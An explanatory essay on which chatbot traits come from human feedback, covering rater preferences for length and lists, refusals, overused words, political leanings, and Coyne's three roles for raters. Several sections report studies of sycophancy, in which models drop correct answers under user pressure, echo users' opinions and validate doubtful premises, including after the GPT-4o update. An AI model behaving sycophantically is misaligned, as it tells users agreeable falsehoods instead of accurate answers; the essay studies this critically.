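Weighting raters' votes by reliability can change the outcome. Suppose 55 raters with a reliability of 0.6 prefer A, and 45 raters with a reliability of 0.9 prefer B. A simple count favours A, but the weighted totals are 33 for A and 40.5 for B. Weighting has corrected the result if the 55 were careless, but it has overruled a real majority if they were ambivalent and reasonably changed their minds. Weighting also cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes, because a rater who misses the same factual error every time is completely consistent and keeps full weight.

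## Which traits of deployed models come from human feedback?

Even consistent, attentive raters can teach a model an unwanted habit. But a chatbot's habits can also come from the guidelines that raters follow, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the weight a developer gives each reward signal, and comparisons by AI judges. If raters favour a trait, human feedback could have caused it. To show that it did, someone has to change the feedback, retrain the model and see whether the trait changes. Few researchers have done this, so most evidence comes from studying the ratings or from comparing a model before and after each stage of training.

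### What people reward when they compare answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven public sets of comparisons. For each set, they trained a small neural network to find 32 ways the two answers in a pair tended to differ. A language model described these differences in words, and the researchers estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for answer length. They left out questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

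| Feature of the answer | Who chose | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | LMArena visitors | +19 |
| Refuses the request | LMArena visitors | −31 |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | Anthropic's 2022 workers | −14 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | Anthropic's 2022 workers | −14 |
| Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Reddit users | +8 |
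| Asserts a definite opinion | PRISM participants | −8 |
| Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM participants | −14 |
| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment annotators | −34 |

Voters on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, are ordinary users, while Anthropic's workers were contract raters. The figures are correlations, so people may have been reacting to something else that tends to accompany a feature. A reward model can learn the feature either way.

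### Length and formatting

People tend to choose longer answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly people favoured various traits in three datasets, where a positive score means they favoured the trait. Wordiness scored 0.34 in MultiPref (which combines expert and non-expert votes), 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from a public chatbot arena. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref and 0.01 in PRISM.

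People differ in these preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what PRISM's 1,396 participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 replies. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. In Community Alignment, replies written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 percentage points less likely to be chosen, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs.

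Human feedback is therefore a very plausible cause of long answers full of lists. Developers can still override this tendency, so the developer of a long-winded deployed chatbot has at least tolerated it. Anthropic, for example, limited the length of Claude Code's answers with one instruction in the prompt.

### Sycophancy

The argument that raters contribute to sycophancy goes back to Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found the behaviour in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in preference data. Shapira and colleagues report that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after Sharma's team allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might choose such an answer because it seems supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake.

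Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. To optimise for the reward, the researchers had a model write many replies and kept the highest-scoring one. This increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others. However, public reward models may have learned partly from AI judges, so the bias towards agreement does not necessarily come from human feedback.

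Some recent evidence points to stages of training before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated (50% would be neutral), and how far it protects the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentages for the base model, then after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release.

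| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 66 → 53 → 48 → 43 | 78 → 61 → 64 → 68 | 59 → 51 → 45 → 46 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 71 → 92 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 → 94 | 72 → 85 → 92 → 94 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 41 → 77 → 74 → 75 | 53 → 84 → 88 → 87 | 48 → 75 → 74 → 74 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced the largest late increase, raising how often OLMo 3 shared the user's opinion by almost 12 points.

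These results don't rule out human raters as a source of these traits, because most of the preferences behind the results were not human. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 made their preference comparisons. For nearly half of OLMo 3's comparisons, a large Qwen model wrote every winning answer and a tiny one wrote every losing answer, so nobody judged the answers. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest, and a GPT model judged Tülu 3's. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models wrote many of the supervised examples. Those models had been through preference training, so human raters' tastes could have reached the open models indirectly.

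Blank and colleagues also found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues had used open questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

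To find the cause, Blank and colleagues retrained the model on the Qwen comparisons alone, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the winners and losers, it gave in 0.6% of the time. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the tiny one, and the new model had evidently learned this difference along with the difference in quality.

Reading the comparisons would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of the 11 contained sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly helped. Training the model only to imitate the winning answers produced less than half of the increase, which suggests that the model learned the behaviour mainly from the contrast between winning and losing answers.

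That finding weakens another of Yang and colleagues' arguments. They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Supervised examples activated it about as much as preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. But if preference training works through the contrast between winning and losing answers, counting examples understates its influence. In all three models, the winning answers activated the pattern more than the losing ones. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone.

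Research on sycophancy may also have used one name for two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often. Tülu 3 did this most often after supervised fine-tuning, and less often after preference training.

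Raters do like agreement, but a model can become sycophantic without that preference. The clearest link between human feedback and sycophancy in a deployed model is still the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI added a reward for users' thumbs-up, but OpenAI has not isolated the cause of the sycophancy.

### Confident answers

Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly models hold their answers. They define a model's lead as the logarithm of the odds between its own answer and the wrong one that a user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

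$$\text{push} \geq \text{lead}$$

Suppose a base model gives the right answer odds of 5 to 1 over the wrong one, a log-odds lead of 1.6. If a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong answer, the model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 4, or odds of about 55 to 1, the same shift leaves the right answer ahead. The post-trained model looks less sycophantic, although the user's claim affects it just as much. It will also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

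In these experiments, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. The released models usually gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy.

Ratings could encourage both high internal probabilities and a confident tone, though the two are different. Anthropic's workers tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty, and crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked more errors in assertive answers. Movva and colleagues note earlier findings that training on the Anthropic comparisons makes models overconfident. But the lead of OLMo 2, another open model, grew at every stage, including supervised fine-tuning, so preferences can be only part of the cause.

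### Refusals

Ordinary users and contract raters have shown opposite preferences about refusals. LMArena's visitors strongly preferred the chatbot that complied with a request, often one for toxic content, while Anthropic's workers preferred the chatbot that declined violent or illegal requests. The difference may come from the people, the prompts or the question they were asked, since Anthropic specifically asked its workers about harmlessness.

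Movva and colleagues tested the effect of human ratings on safety by changing some of them. They first trained a small reward model on the original LMArena votes and measured how often it picked the safe answer out of four. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons that were most clearly between a refusal and harmful content, and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, and its performance on other subjects did not decline.

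This is strong evidence that votes shape how a reward model scores refusals, although the researchers did not train a chatbot with that model. It also suggests that a chatbot's caution comes largely from its developer's choices about whose ratings to use and what to ask the raters.

### Favourite words and the "delve" theory

Chatbots overuse certain words, and a popular theory is that this comes from the regional English of the people who trained them. In a 2024 Guardian article, Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is far more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that workers had passed it on to ChatGPT.

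Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked this against a large collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.7 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It was most common in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. This does not fully refute Hern, because news is not business English and ChatGPT may have written some of the articles. But the theory is also only plausible if Nigerian raters had a large influence on ChatGPT, and the contractors for its predecessor, InstructGPT, were mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia.

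Ugwuanyi argues that rating guidelines have the opposite effect. Developers commonly tell raters to reward correctness and consistency, which in practice favours standard English, even when the raters speak another variety. The theory has also done some harm. After the investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign of ChatGPT in 2024, African writers complained that people would now suspect them of cheating for using words they had learned at school.

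A broader version of the theory is that raters from any country favour such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The post-trained version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts, similar in content and length, in which one abstract contained many more of the overused words, and recruited 400 people in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines to choose between the paired abstracts. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of the words.

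The 52.4% preference is weak support. The main statistical test treats every choice as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the figure differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its results imply that 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. Even if the preference is real, it is small. With the penalty coefficient of 0.2 used earlier, training would turn it into a 62% share, far short of a 29-fold increase. And when the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the most overused word, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

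The study cannot test the regional theory because 90% of the participants were in Africa and none were in Britain or the United States. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by the same two researchers, suggests another explanation, that rushed raters treat impressive words as a quick sign of quality. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require showing the same pairs to raters in Lagos, London and Kuala Lumpur, with and without a time limit.

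Raters may also make a model's answers less varied by preferring text that feels familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues call this "typicality bias", report evidence of it in preference data, and argue that it helps explain why post-trained models give such similar answers. This bias is probably not the only reason, since maximising the average reward narrows a model's answers even when raters don't prefer familiar text.

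### Moral and political leanings

There is less evidence that raters' politics shape deployed models. Researchers encouraged PRISM's participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion. The participants preferred a neutral tone. They disliked replies that took a firm side, but they disliked replies that declined to express any view even more. A model trained on their ratings would learn to discuss both sides, which is a norm about how to argue that favours neither left nor right.

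Ratings can also seem political when they aren't. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disliked answers that emphasised sustainability, yet 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject in general, even when a user asks about recycling.

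At release, the models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. A questionnaire about such a model's politics may measure its response to hints in the questions more than any fixed position.

Raters' backgrounds matter to some extent. Movva and colleagues found that preferences varied with annotators' country, gender and politics, so hiring different people could change what a model learns. But they did not test this directly by training a separate chatbot on each group's ratings and comparing the results. A model's leanings may also come from written policies, since a developer may tell both its raters and its models how to handle controversial subjects.

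### How to tell the causes apart

To isolate one influence, a researcher has to change it while keeping the others fixed.

| Possible cause | What to change | Closest existing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' tastes | The group that judges the same answers under the same instructions | Movva and colleagues altered LMArena votes directly |
| Written guidelines | The instructions, with the same raters and answers | None of the studies described here |
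| Reward weights | The weights, with the same reward models | Meta's test of rewards for users' hearts |
| AI-made preferences | The models that write or judge the answers | Blank and colleagues swapped winners and losers |

The experiments on weights and AI-made preferences are the most convincing because both teams trained new chatbots and measured the trait. These changes are also the cheapest to make, because testing raters' tastes or guidelines properly means paying for thousands of new judgements and then for training on each set.

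Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. They propose a test that would need only a small change in procedure, in which a developer gives half of the prompts to other raters, trains a model on each half and compares the two models.

### Three roles for a rater

Knowing where a trait came from does not settle whether a model should have it. If most raters want lists, whether a developer should follow or overrule them depends on why their judgement counts. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three possible roles for raters' judgement.

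Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. The raters should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them at will. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT contractors roughly this way.

Under the evidence model, raters know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. The designers may disagree with the raters, but they would be irrational to ignore them.

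Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the people the system affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater has no such right, but a random or representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits our policy? | As error, to correct against the designers' own answers |
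| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the finding, to record as a percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

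Suppose that 70 of 100 raters think a chatbot should not repeat a swear word from a song lyric. If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can look at the lyric and decide for themselves. If their role is to provide evidence about public opinion, the developer learns that 70% of them object, and might respond with a warning or a setting. If they have the authority to decide, the majority prevails and the chatbot leaves the word out, perhaps with some protection for the other 30.

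The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority suits the extension model but defeats the purpose of a representative sample. Coyne finds such conflicts in well-known projects. For example, Anthropic let its workers interpret "harmless" for themselves but also discussed difficult cases with them on Slack, which made their judgements less independent.

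Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. Designers can decide on style, since the product is theirs. Knowledgeable people should check facts, the community should decide what counts as offensive, and a representative group should decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. Much of the trouble with sycophancy seems to come from confusing these roles. Whether a user's claim is true is a question of fact, so a majority vote for an agreeable but false answer is bad evidence that the claim is true.

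### Objections and replies

One objection is that hired workers cannot hold authority over the company that hires them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to oversee their own conduct, and that a company could likewise commit to accepting its raters' decisions. That is possible in principle but far from current practice, in which many raters do not know who the client is.

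The public may also choose badly, as LMArena's votes against refusals suggest. But those voters were self-selected visitors comparing two replies, and nobody asked them what a chatbot should refuse in general. A representative group with time to discuss the question might answer differently. Some developers have tried a similar approach, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group writes the principles and a model applies them to individual answers. The group can be chosen to be representative, for example. Coyne also accepts that authority has limits, so a group could not define "harmful" however it liked.

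Even in a representative group, minorities can be outvoted. The 18% of Community Alignment's annotators who preferred paragraphs would lose every vote on formatting. Jury learning, a 2022 proposal that Coyne cites, predicts how each rater would judge an item and lets the developer choose which groups count and in what proportion. The developer then has to defend those proportions openly. Personalisation avoids the vote by learning each person's preferences. Movva and colleagues learned individual annotators' taste for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations each, but did not personalise for political preferences, to avoid creating echo chambers. Personalisation improved their predictions by only about one percentage point.

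It is also unclear whether people's stated principles or their choices between replies should count. Chen found that people's general priorities did little to predict which specific features they rewarded. Someone may sincerely want accuracy and still choose the longer, friendlier reply. If the same people voted on principles and on individual replies, the two votes could therefore bind a developer to different things.

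One objection to the extension model is that a handful of designers should not decide how a chatbot talks to everyone else. Its main advantage is that the company remains responsible. Coyne warns against the reverse, in which a company keeps control of the decisions but claims that experts or the public made them. If the chatbot then does harm, the company can shift some of the blame to raters who never had any real power.

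Finally, separate ratings for each quality cost more, and someone must decide how much weight each quality gets. Coyne replies that a single overall rating also contains hidden weights, and that designers, experts or the public could set them. At OpenAI, the company's own staff set the weights.
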